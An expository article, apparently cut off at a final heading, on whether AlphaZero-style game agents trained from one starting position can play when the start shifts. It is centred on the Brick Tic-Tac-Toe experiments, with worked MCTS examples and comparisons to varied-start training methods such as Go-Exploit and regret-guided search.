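# Whether AlphaZero-style game agents can play from a starting position they were not trained on

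## How AlphaZero-style agents learn, and what changes when the starting position moves

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In AlphaZero-style agents, which share its design, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, a tree search uses this information to look ahead, and the network trains on the search results. Usually, every practice game begins from the same starting position. The question is how well such an agent plays from a slightly different starting position without further training.

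In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) built a small game to test whether an AlphaZero-style agent can play from a starting position it was not trained on. Two players take turns on a 7×7 grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. One square holds a brick and can't be played. If the board fills up with no four in a row, the second player wins. With perfect play, the first player can always win, wherever the brick is. They trained an agent with the brick on the centre square, D4 (the training board), then moved the brick one step diagonally to E5 (the test board). Playing first against the same opponent, the agent won every game on the training board and lost every game on the test board.

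In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and trained a separate copy for each game. After nine hours and 44 million practice games, the chess copy played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the day, and lost none. *WallZero* (2026) applies the same method to the board game WallGo.

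### The network and the search

The network takes a board position, *s*, and returns a policy prior and a value estimate, *v*. The policy prior gives each move a probability before any search. The value estimate is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game for the player about to move.

The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations one at a time and returns more often to the promising ones. Each pass, called a simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree built so far until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that new position once. The search then carries the value back up the path and updates the average for every move on it, flipping the sign at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the simulation reaches a finished game,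 the search uses the true result instead of the network's evaluation.

At each fork the search picks the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT. In the form that Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, give, the score of move *a* in position *s* is

score(a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations through the move, and starts at 0 for an untried move. P(s,a) is the network's policy prior for the move. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, N(s,a) is the number that then took this move, and c is a constant that sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits them.

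Suppose there are three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has made 16 visits so far, so that √N(s) is 4.

| Move | Policy prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.50 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 × 4 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Centre | 0.40 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 × 4 / 6 = 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Right | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.30 |

The left move has the better average, but the next simulation goes to the centre move because the search has tried it less often than its prior warrants. If the new position turns out to be bad, with a value of −0.35, the centre's average drops to 0.15 and its score to about 0.39, so the following simulation goes left.

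When the simulations run out, the agent normally plays the move with the most visits. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, and Tan and Motani's agent used 100. Much of the playing strength comes from this search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's direct predecessor, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above its opponent wins about three games in four.

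### What self-play trains the network on

In self-play the agent plays both sides. For each position in a finished game it keeps the position, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move, and the final result. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game for the player to move (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and v is the value estimate. π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, p(a) is the policy prior for that move, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term is the sum of the squares of the network's weights, θ, multiplied by a small constant k (0.0001 in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe). This term discourages the network from fitting its examples too closely.

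Suppose a search over the three moves above, with priors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, ends with visit shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that the value estimate was 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is about 0.92, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.90 if the priors matched the visit shares exactly. So training raises the value estimate and shifts a little probability from the centre move to the left one. The next round of games uses the updated network, whose better outputs make the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better targets. Visit shares are more plentiful than game results, since, as Trudeau and Bowling point out, every position in a game yields its own set of visit shares, while the whole game yields one result.

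In this loop, the network trains only on positions that the practice games reach. If every game begins from one starting position, the training data contain only positions that legal moves can produce from there. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, the brick never moves, so training games with the brick at D4 share no positions with test games that have it at E5.

Even among reachable positions, training coverage is very uneven. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each position came up in the training games of AlphaZero agents. In Connect Four and Pentago, the counts followed a power law, with the frequency of the *n*-th most common position roughly proportional to 1/n^α and α between about 0.8 and 1.0. At α = 1, the thousandth most common position turns up a thousandth as often as the most common one. In Connect Four, they also compared the agents' value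 estimates with those of a solver that computes each position's true result. The error was smallest on the most frequent positions and tended to grow as positions became rarer. Greater difficulty does not explain this, since rare positions tend to come later in the game and the solver needed far less time for them.

An agent that always played the move it rated highest would see very little of the game, so designers add variety in a few standard ways. One is to pick early moves at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited each move. AlphaGo Zero did this for the first 30 moves and Tan and Motani's agent for the first 10. AlphaZero's case is less clear. Its paper implies that it did so for the whole game, but the published pseudocode stopped after 15 moves, according to *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), a post from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project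 that rebuilt the program for chess. Another way is to mix random noise into the policy prior at the root of the search, which is the position where the agent must move. In AlphaGo Zero the noise made up a quarter of the prior. The last is to train on mirrored or rotated copies of games where the rules are symmetrical. AlphaGo Zero used all eight symmetries of the Go board, AlphaZero used none, and Tan and Motani used four reflections.

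These devices add variety to the positions that follow the starting position, but not to the starting position itself. Mirroring leaves the brick in place because D4 is the exact centre of a 7×7 board. The variety from random early moves is also limited. Trudeau and Bowling counted the distinct positions AlphaZero visited at each depth of Connect Four, and the count began to drop sharply at move 10, exactly where their agent stopped choosing moves at random.

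A fixed-start agent is one whose practice games all began from the same position. Some descendants of AlphaZero are not fixed-start agents. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the original as always restarting from the empty board, and contrasts it with programs such as KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that begins some practice games from altered positions taken from earlier games.

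### Kinds of change at test time

In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, a shifted start changes only the layout before the first move; the rules, goal and board size stay the same. Chess960 similarly shuffles the pieces on the back rank and otherwise keeps to normal chess. Moving the brick changes which square is off limits, but it is more natural to count this as a change of layout than a change of rules, because the brick is part of the board that the agent receives as input and the rule "nobody may play on a brick" applies wherever the brick is.

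When a rule changes, and not just the starting position, what an agent has learned may be wrong even where the board looks familiar. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a chess-playing network on Chess960 and on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Horde changes both the starting position and the goal, so poor play there is harder to trace to one cause.

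A change in board size can prevent an agent from playing at all. Tan and Motani's network ends in 49 outputs, one for each square of its grid, so it cannot play on an 8×8 board without being redesigned.

Finally, an unusual opponent can steer a game from the ordinary start into positions that the agent rarely or never met in training. The agent could have reached these positions during training, but its usual moves led elsewhere. Some tests that appear to change the starting position are milder still. AlphaZero convincingly beat Stockfish from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and Silver and colleagues concluded that it had mastered "a wide spectrum of chess play". But AlphaZero had often played all 12 openings in its own training games, so the test showed breadth among familiar positions and left the effect of a shifted start unknown.

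### Why the answer is not obvious in advance

A shifted start affects the agent's search and its network differently. The search uses an exact copy of the rules, which still hold on the new board, so it will not try to play on a brick and it scores finished games correctly. The network provides the policy prior and the value estimate, and it has not been trained on boards like the new one.

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, study agents that navigate altered mazes. They argue that with an arbitrarily large number of simulations, the search would eventually make up for the network's errors. The practical question is how many simulations it needs. On a Brick Tic-Tac-Toe board, there are 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways to play the first two moves, and the earliest possible win comes on the seventh. A search from the opening position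 therefore depends heavily on the network's evaluations of unfinished games, and a bad policy prior can also steer it away from a good move.

Silver and colleagues, however, suggested that MCTS copes well with a network's mistakes because it averages over many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel. This is plausible when some estimates are too high and others too low. The argument is weaker for a shifted start, where every position in the tree contains the same unfamiliar feature. That feature might push all the estimates in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the shared error. Experiments are needed to show which kind of error a moved brick causes, and Tamassia and Böhmer noted that the problem had received limited attention.

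### Memorisation and strategy as predictions

People discussing these failures often ask whether the agent has memorised the game or understood it. The distinction is useful here only if an agent that had memorised the game would play differently from one that understood it.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) defines memorisation as accurate play on positions like those in the training data, and generalisation as accurate play on positions unlike them. It uses three grades of unfamiliarity: well-known opening positions, positions after 20 random half-moves, and pieces scattered at random over the board. The grading is helpful for game agents because a new starting position can differ slightly or greatly from the one used in training. The definition of memorisation is less helpful, because an agent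 with a sound grasp of the game would also play familiar positions well, so only unfamiliar positions can be used to distinguish memorisation from generalisation.

Mészáros and colleagues distinguish making legal moves in unfamiliar settings from adapting when the rules stay the same but different initial conditions make the learned strategies a poor choice. Making legal moves doesn't test an AlphaZero-style agent, because it has a copy of the rules and automatically excludes illegal moves. Changing the starting position tests something close to the ability to adapt.

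An AlphaZero-style agent's search can find some good moves whatever its network has learned, so the fair comparison is with the same search using an untrained network. An agent has memorised to the extent that its skill depends on the particular positions it trained on. On unseen positions, its network should help the search little more than an untrained one would, and may even lead it to worse moves. An agent has a strategy to the extent that its skill depends on relations that recur across positions, such as a row of three with both ends open, which wins anywhere on the board. That agent should keep most of its advantage on any unseen position where those relations still decide the game.

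Both can be true of the same agent. It might handle open rows of three anywhere and still have no usable response to a brick in a new place. Losing a game from a shifted start is as consistent with this mixture as with pure memorisation.

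## The case that the agent memorised its starting position

Tan and Motani concluded that their Brick Tic-Tac-Toe agent seemed to have memorised its training board, which had the brick at D4, because it won no games with the brick at E5. They reasoned that it should have won all of those games too if it had learned how to win around a brick, and not just a sequence of winning moves for D4.

### The board and the players

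The brick leaves 48 free squares on the 7×7 grid, so each player makes at most 24 moves. A line of four can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. A full board counts as a win for the second player, so there are no draws, and the second player can win just by preventing the first from completing a line.

Moving the brick one step, from D4 to E5, affects a fair amount of the board. An empty 7×7 grid has 88 lines of four squares. A brick at D4 blocks 16 of them, and a brick at E5 blocks 11. The move opens 13 lines that were blocked in training and blocks 8 that were open.

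Seven players took part in the tournament. Tan and Motani also timed each one, averaging over 100 moves from the opening position.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any legal move | 0.000006 |
| MCTS 1000 | 1,000 simulations, with random play to judge new positions | 1.88 |
| MCTS 10000 | The same with 10,000 simulations | 18.8 |
| Minimax | Looks two moves ahead and scores the result with a table | 0.97 |
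| AlphaZero NS | Plays the move with the highest policy prior, with no search | 0.51 |
| AlphaZero 100 | The same network with 100 simulations | 5.99 |
| AlphaZero 1000 | The same network with 1,000 simulations | 54.87 |

The two MCTS players have no neural network and need no training. They judge a new position by playing random moves from it until the game ends and recording who won.

The Minimax agent needs no training either. It considers each of its own moves and each possible reply, skipping those that cannot affect its choice, and scores the resulting positions. Each score is a sum over every line of four squares on the board, using values the experimenters wrote by hand.

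| What the four squares contain | First player's pieces | Second player's pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One piece at the end of the line | 0.0000015 | −0.000001 |
| One piece with empty squares on both sides | 0.000003 | −0.000002 |
| Two pieces | 0.00015 | −0.0001 |
| Two adjacent pieces with both ends empty | 0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| Three pieces | 0.015 | −0.01 |
| Four pieces | 1.5 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

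The Minimax agent values a line with three pieces 50 to 100 times as much as a line with two, so it gives priority to making and stopping threes. The first player's lines count 1.5 times as much because the first player has the initiative, and this extra weight makes the second player more inclined to block. The values are the same everywhere on the board, and a line containing a brick scores zero, so the agent has nothing to relearn when the brick moves.

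The three AlphaZero players share one trained network and differ only in how much they search during the test. The network resembles the standard AlphaZero design. In each round of training, the agent played itself until it had collected 6,000 new positions, counting reflections, and then trained on random batches of stored positions. It completed 850 rounds in two weeks, which makes about 5.1 million positions, all with the brick at D4.

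### The results

Each pairing played 100 games on each board. The scores give the first player's wins, then the second player's.

| First player | Second player | Training board (D4) | Test board (E5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three AlphaZero players | Minimax | 100–0 | 0–100 |
| MCTS 10000 | Minimax | 51–49 | 51–49 |
| MCTS 1000 | Minimax | 9–91 | 9–91 |
| Minimax | A copy of itself, AlphaZero 1000 or either MCTS player | 100–0 | 100–0 |
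| MCTS 10000 | MCTS 1000 | 100–0 | 100–0 |
| MCTS 1000 | MCTS 10000 | 15–85 | 15–85 |
| Either MCTS player | A copy of itself | 70–30 | 70–30 |
| Any other player | Random | 100–0 | 100–0 |
| Random | Any other player | 0–100 | 0–100 |
| Random | Random | 60–40 | 53–47 |

Only the AlphaZero players' results against Minimax depend on the board. They were the best challengers to Minimax on the training board, but on the test board they did worse than MCTS, a search that judges positions by random play. AlphaZero 1000, which uses a trained network, won no games on the test board, while MCTS 1000 won nine with the same 1,000 simulations per move.

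### The argument for memorisation

The case for memorisation rests on several of these results together. First, the test board is winnable. Tan and Motani argue that the first player can force a win wherever the brick is, and Minimax won all its games as first player on both boards. They add that the test board should, if anything, be easier for the first player, because a brick away from the centre leaves more open space. So a harder starting position doesn't explain the losses.

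The network had learned the game it trained on. AlphaZero NS, which has no search to correct its mistakes, beat Minimax in all 100 games on the training board. Tan and Motani call this perfect play, but it is a perfect record against only one opponent, and if neither player varied its moves, the hundred games could be one game repeated. Still, the result shows that the network alone had learned enough to beat the strongest other player in the tournament.

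Increasing the search from 100 to 1,000 simulations per move should have helped if what the agent had learned was roughly right for the test board and only needed refining. AlphaZero 1000 still lost every game, despite taking nearly 55 seconds per move against about one second for Minimax. A badly misdirected search could produce the same result, but what the network had learned misdirected the search, so the fault still lies in training.

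The agent's skill was complete on one board but useless against the same opponent when the brick started one step away. Memorisation explains this well, because a player that understood why its moves won would probably keep at least some of its wins. Outside board games, Tamassia and Böhmer found that standard AlphaZero agents similarly struggled in mazes whose gaps had moved since training.

The argument's weak point is its standard. Tan and Motani expected an agent that had learned the concept of winning with a brick to win every game on the test board. But an agent could understand most of the game and still make one serious mistake in an unfamiliar position, and one such mistake may be enough to lose to a strong opponent. If it made the same mistake each time, it would lose all 100 games.

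### Why the first player should win

The claim that the first player can always win comes from the paper's appendix. It relies on a pattern called the "Unblockable-3", which is three pieces in a row with an empty square at each end, such as C2, D2 and E2 with B2 and F2 empty. The opponent can fill only one end, so the player completes four in a row at the other unless the opponent wins first.

The appendix describes how to reach this pattern in a few moves:

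1. The first player opens at C3. A piece can form lines in four directions (its row, its column and two diagonals), and with the brick in the centre three of these are usable.
2. The second player blocks one direction.
3. The first player adds a second piece next to the first in an open direction. This threatens to make an Unblockable-3, so the second player has to block again.
4. The first player places a third piece so that it pairs with the first piece in one direction and with the second piece in another. That creates two threats at once.
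5. The second player can block only one of them. The first player turns the other into an Unblockable-3 and wins with the fifth piece.

The appendix's headings label the two brick squares D3 and E4, but the main text labels them D4 and E5. Numbering the rows from zero would explain the difference, but the appendix also uses the main text's labels in places, so it's unclear which square C3 refers to there. The examples below use the main text's labels.

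The appendix only sketches a proof, since it follows one defence and doesn't check the others. Uiterwijk's *Solving Strong and Weak 4-in-a-Row* provides some independent support. It uses a computer solver to show that the first player wins ordinary four in a row, with no brick, on a 5×6 board. The first player still wins if the 5×6 area sits inside a larger board and only the second player may use the squares around it. This result applies to most Brick Tic-Tac-Toe boards, because the grid contains a 5×6 area without a brick whenever the brick is outside the central nine squares. The first player can then win by staying inside that area.

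D4 and E5 are both among the central nine, and every 5×6 area on the grid contains them. The claim that the first player has the advantage on both tournament boards therefore depends on the appendix and on Minimax's unbeaten record as first player, which together are good evidence but not proof.

### Could the agent have won by repeating its moves?

The appendix uses the same set of moves that won on the training board to show that the first player can win on the test board. If those moves win on both boards, an agent that had simply memorised them could have repeated them at E5 and won. Losing every game would then be evidence against this kind of memorisation.

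Whether repetition works depends on how the second player replies. In an example game with the structure the appendix describes, the first player opens at C3 and continues with D2 and C2. In the first column of replies below, the second player starts with D3. In the second column, it starts with D4, which is possible only on the test board.

| Move | Either board, reply at D3 | Test board, reply at D4 |
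|---|---|---|
| First player | C3 | C3 |
| Second player | D3 | D4 |
| First player | D2, making a diagonal pair | D2, making a diagonal pair |
| Second player | B4, blocking the diagonal | B4, blocking the diagonal |
| First player | C2, making two more pairs | C2, making two more pairs |
| Second player | C4, blocking the column | C4, blocking the column and making three in a row |
| First player | E2, making an Unblockable-3 | A4, blocking one end |
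| Second player | B2, blocking one end | E4, completing four in a row |
| First player | F2, completing four in a row | – |

The same moves win on both boards after the reply at D3, but lose after the reply at D4. The second player's blocks at B4 and C4 then form an Unblockable-3 with its piece at D4, since A4 and E4 are empty. This couldn't happen on the training board, where the brick at D4 blocked any row of four through B4 and C4.

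Moving the brick gives both players new ways to win, because either can use the 13 newly opened lines, all of which run through D4. The example also shows a gap in the appendix's reasoning, which treats a blocking move as only a block. To win on the test board, the first player has to watch for blocks that also build a line and may have to depart from the plan.

The losses therefore don't rule out a stored sequence of moves, because Minimax might have answered with D4 or some other move that the sequence didn't allow for. Its replies can't be determined from the win counts alone. But "the agent memorised the winning moves" is an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't explain why those moves stopped working.

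### Memorising moves and memorising boards

A better reason to doubt that the agent stored a list of moves is that its network doesn't work that way. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) distinguish open-loop behaviour, which follows a fixed sequence of actions, from closed-loop behaviour, which chooses each action after looking at the current state. They studied Atari games, which play out identically whenever the player's actions are identical, so a program can score well by finding a good sequence and repeating it without looking at the screen.

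One program of this kind, called the Brute, scored an average of 6,909 points in the game Asterix. DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen, scored 3,501. Machado and colleagues changed the games so that they repeated the previous action instead of the new one on a quarter of the time steps. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score dropped from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's stayed about the same.

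The AlphaZero agent's results look rather like the Brute's, in that excellent scores collapse after a small change. But the agent is closed-loop, meaning its network receives the whole board, including the brick, before every move. The network has no record of a planned sequence to follow. The agent also trained with random early moves and noise in its search, so a single sequence of moves would have worked poorly in self-play.

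A closed-loop agent can still memorise. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in mazes that they could see. The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, and all of them reached the best possible score on their training mazes. On new mazes, their scores varied greatly, and the agents trained on only 10 did badly.

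In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned which objects in each training maze were good and which were bad. The agents could not judge an object's value from its appearance, so they could score well only by learning the right answers for each maze separately. With small sets of mazes, they did this almost perfectly. Random starting points and randomly repeated actions did not reliably prevent the memorisation. Tan and Motani's agent also trained with some randomness, but this result makes that weaker evidence against memorisation.

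Unlike AlphaZero, these agents have no search and no opponent. But in both cases, neither a perfect training record nor the ability to see the board shows that an agent has learned something general. Training the AlphaZero agent from one starting position is like training one of these agents on a single maze.

### What the network may have learned about D4

The memorisation explanation is more plausible if it means that the agent learned a good deal about four in a row, but in a way that depended on the brick being at D4. The agent probably didn't memorise its 5.1 million training positions one by one.

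*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how an agent can come to rely on its usual path through a simple maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. A trained agent takes one path when the signal is green and another when it is purple. Once it follows these paths reliably, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can identify the correct goal from the path it is on. The researchers then added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. The trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal, and their scores dropped.

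The agents' rule, "on this path, go to this goal", was correct in every situation they normally met. They looked at where they were before each step rather than following a stored list of moves. But the rule relied on a regularity that held only while nothing disturbed their usual route. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own behaviour creates the misleading regularity.

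In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, the experimenters never moved the brick during training, so even an agent that explored every legal game from the training board would have found D4 always blocked. It could therefore treat the centre as unusable without learning what a brick does. That rule would work in training, but on the test board the agent would overlook lines through D4 and might try to build lines through E5, where the brick now sits.

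The training method makes the first error likely. The policy prior is trained to match the search, which never tried D4 because the move was illegal. Depending on how the program handles illegal moves, the network either learned to give D4 almost no probability or learned nothing about it. No training position had a piece on D4, so the network had no examples of what one is worth there. The game in the table above is the kind of loss that would follow, with the second player building a row through a square that the first player doesn't evaluate as dangerous. A low prior for D4 could also make the search slow to consider the move for either side.

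Networks of this type apply the same pattern detectors to every part of the board, so a detector that recognises three in a row elsewhere might still recognise it through D4. But the later layers, which turn these patterns into moves and values, can treat each square differently, and training did not reward them for using information from the centre.

The agents kept some of their skill when the board changed. AlphaZero NS won all 200 of its test-board games against the random player, 100 in each seat. If the network's output had become meaningless, it should have done little better than the random player does against itself. But the random player is easy to beat. A player that went first and filled four squares in a row, ignoring its opponent, would finish without interruption in about 87% of games against random moves, and could usually start another line in the rest. The result suggests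 that AlphaZero NS still put its pieces in rows, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could defend. In a wider test with the brick on every square in turn, AlphaZero 100 also won 139 of 490 games against Minimax, so it had some skill on boards other than the training board.

These results therefore best fit a limited form of memorisation, in which the agent's responses depended on the brick being at D4 and failed against a strong opponent when it was not. If this explanation is right, then in the lost games the agent should often have failed to block lines through D4 or wasted moves on lines through E5. The network's value estimates should also have stayed too high as those losses developed. The win counts are not enough to check these predictions, but the trained network is public, so anyone could replay the games to check them.

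## The case that one starting position teaches too little

If the agent's skill depended on the brick being at D4, the cause may be its practice games rather than the AlphaZero method. On this view, the same kind of network and search could learn to play around a brick on any square if the practice games started from more than one board.

The network's input makes this plausible. It consists of three 7×7 grids of zeros and ones, which mark the player's own pieces, the opponent's pieces and the brick. For the fixed-start agent, the brick grid was identical in every training example, so using it could not improve the network's predictions. Once the brick moves between games, positions with the same pieces can call for different moves, and the network needs the brick grid to predict them.

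### Training on two and three positions

Tan and Motani trained two more agents to test the idea. One agent's practice games began with the brick at either D3 or D4, chosen at random, and the other's began with it at C3, D3 or D4. With 100 simulations per move, both agents beat Minimax in all 100 games as first player on the training board. They also won all 100 on the test board, where the fixed-start agent had lost every game. Tan and Motani suggest that the varied starts let the network learn what the brick does.

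These scores don't distinguish the two new agents, so Tan and Motani ran a wider test with the brick on each of the 49 squares in turn. Each agent played 490 games against Minimax, ten per square, and went first in every game. They ran the test with 100 simulations per move and again with 1,000.

| Brick squares in training | Wins with 100 simulations | Wins with 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
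| D4 | 139 (28.4%) | 364 (74.3%) |
| D3, D4 | 306 (62.4%) | 415 (84.7%) |
| C3, D3, D4 | 443 (90.4%) | 483 (98.6%) |

With 100 simulations, adding D3 to the training more than doubled the win rate, and adding C3 as well more than tripled it. Extra search helped all three agents, but the fixed-start agent still did poorly on the test board. The agent trained on three squares won more often with 100 simulations than the fixed-start agent did with 1,000. None of the agents matched Minimax, which won all 490 of its games as first player.

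The 490 games provide less evidence than 490 independent games would. None of the six totals is a multiple of ten, so the ten games on each board did not always end the same way, but many of them may still have been near copies of each other. Only ten of the 49 boards are different if rotations and mirror images count as the same board.

### What the mirrored games added

Tan and Motani trained on "4 reflections" of each practice game. They don't list the reflections, but they probably mean the original board and the board flipped left to right, top to bottom, and both ways.

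C3 is in the third row and third column, so flipping the board both ways moves it to the fifth row and fifth column, which is E5. The agent trained on C3, D3 and D4 had therefore already trained on positions with the brick at E5, the test board on which it scored 100–0. Other readings of "4 reflections", such as those including the diagonals, also take C3 to E5. The calculation assumes that C3 follows the main text's labels and not the appendix's, which is likely because the same results table calls the training board D4.

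The agent trained on D3 and D4 had no such help from symmetry. Reflections don't move D4, and D3 is beside the centre on the middle row, so no reflection or rotation can move it to a diagonal neighbour of the centre like E5. This agent's 100–0 score therefore shows real transfer to a board it had never seen.

The 490-game test needs the same correction, because it includes boards from training. The table below excludes them, assuming each agent won all ten games on every board it had trained on. The agent trained on three squares, for example, is left with 443 − 70 = 373 wins in 420 games.

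| Brick squares in training | With mirror images | Unseen boards | Win rate with 100 simulations | Win rate with 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | D4 | 48 | 26.9% | 73.8% |
| D3, D4 | D3, D4, D5 | 46 | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| C3, D3, D4 | C3, C5, D3, D4, D5, E3, E5 | 42 | 88.8% | 98.3% |

These rates assume that each agent won every game on its training boards. If it lost any, more of its wins came from unseen boards, so the rates are the lowest possible. The correction makes little difference. The agents' sets of unseen boards differ, but the comparison also holds on the 42 boards that were new to all three. With 100 simulations, and on the same assumption, the fixed-start agent won at most 30.7% of its games on those boards, and the agent trained on D3 and D4 won at most 63.3%.

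This is strong evidence that AlphaZero's design doesn't prevent it from coping with a moved brick. But the fixed-start agent could still have memorised its play, because it was never penalised in its practice games for relying on the brick being at D4.

The effect of adding D3 fits the earlier explanation that the fixed-start agent lost because it overlooked lines through the centre. With the brick at D3, the centre is open, so the network gets examples of pieces on D4 and their value. Counting mirrored games, 11 of the 13 lines that the test board opens up were already open in some of the practice games of the agent trained on D3 and D4. Its win on the test board therefore shows that it could handle an open centre, but is weaker evidence that it understood a brick at E5, since it might have won without needing to play near that square.

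Tan and Motani trained one agent of each kind, and training runs differ by chance, so the exact gaps between the agents are uncertain. They also added the squares in a fixed order, so the jump from 60.0% to 88.8% could come from adding a third square, whichever it was, or from adding C3 specifically. Adding C3 also adds its three mirror images, whereas adding D3 adds only one.

### Starting practice games partway through

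Other researchers have varied where self-play begins, mostly to make agents learn faster. Trudeau and Bowling designed a variant called Go-Exploit to give AlphaZero more varied practice deep in the game:

1. The program keeps an archive of positions, which at first contains only the usual start.
2. Before each practice game, it chooses at random whether to begin from the usual start or from a position in the archive.
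3. It plays on from there as AlphaZero would, with some randomness in the first few moves.
4. When the game ends, it adds the game's unfinished positions to the archive.

One version keeps every position it has visited, and another keeps only the most recent ones. Two others store positions reached during search, including some that never came up in play.

By the end of training, the four versions of Go-Exploit scored 59–64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64–67% in Go on a 9×9 board. Their value estimates were also more accurate. In Connect Four, the average squared error on positions from ordinary games was 0.196 for AlphaZero and between 0.151 and 0.170 for Go-Exploit, even though AlphaZero had trained only on games from the usual start and Go-Exploit had spent much of its training elsewhere. One likely reason is that games that start partway through are shorter. In Connect Four,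 Go-Exploit finished more than 323 games per round of training, compared with AlphaZero's 147, so it had more than twice as many separate results to learn from.

The gain was mainly in learning speed. Trudeau and Bowling note that, with different settings, AlphaZero could reach the same final win rate against a reference program in Connect Four, but more slowly. In 9×9 Go, all the agents ended at similar levels against that program. Trudeau and Bowling did not test whether Go-Exploit could play from a starting position outside its training.

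KataGo, the open-source Go program, also varies how its practice games start. It picks the first few moves of a game from the policy prior, without search. Occasionally it returns to a position from an earlier game and plays a different move there. Sometimes it takes an early position, samples several moves at random, and continues with the one its network rates highest. When Trudeau and Bowling added these features to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it learned slightly faster, but the improvement was much smaller than Go-Exploit's.

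### Returning to mistakes

Go-Exploit picks from its archive at random, so as the agent improves, it starts more and more games from positions it has already mastered. Tsai and colleagues instead send the agent back to positions it misjudged, which they identify by regret. A position's regret is the average squared difference between the search's value for the chosen move and the game's final result, taken over every position from that one to the end of the game.

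Suppose a player's last three positions had values of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, and the player then lost, for a result of −1. The squared differences are 3.24, 1.96 and 0.16, so the regret of the first position is their average, about 1.79. The regret would have been close to 0 if all three values had been close to −1.

The method runs alongside normal training:

1. An addition to the network scores every position in a game, and every position in its searches, by how much regret it is likely to have. The program selects the highest.
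2. If the position occurred in the game, the program calculates its regret from the result. If it occurred only in a search, another addition to the network estimates the regret.
3. The position enters a list of 100 if there is room, or if its regret is higher than the lowest on the list.
4. Half of all practice games begin from the empty board and half from a position on the list. The choice strongly favours high regret: a position with twice the regret of another is 1,024 times as likely to come up.
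5. After each game from a listed position, the program replaces its regret with the average of the old figure and the new one. Positions that the agent has mastered gradually drop out of use.

Tsai and colleagues compared this method with AlphaZero and Go-Exploit in 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, using the same amount of training data for each. On average, it finished 77 Elo points above AlphaZero (an expected score of about 61%) and 89 above Go-Exploit. In two of the three games, Go-Exploit led AlphaZero early but ended slightly below it. In a separate experiment, they used the method to continue training an already strong 9×9 Go agent. The agent's win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%, while the same amount of extra training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit made almost no difference.

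So the agents learned faster, and the strong agent gained strength where the other methods had stalled. Tsai and colleagues also made one small check on transfer. A 9×9 Go position that the program often returned to required White to create a seki, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other's stones. During training, the agent's win rate from that position rose from 47% to over 90%. From another position with the same pattern, it rose from 47% to 85%. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and the same pattern decided the game in both positions.

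Changing what the network trains on can also make it play worse. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020) tried three such changes in 14 board games in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, using a simpler learner than a deep network. They gave short and long games equal weight, replayed the most informative positions more often, and steered practice games towards positions where the learner disagreed with its search. Performance improved greatly early in training in some games, but later got worse in others.

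All these methods begin practice games only from positions that legal moves can reach from the usual start. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, they might have produced a stronger agent on the training board, but every position they stored would still have had the brick at D4.

### Forced openings in Hex

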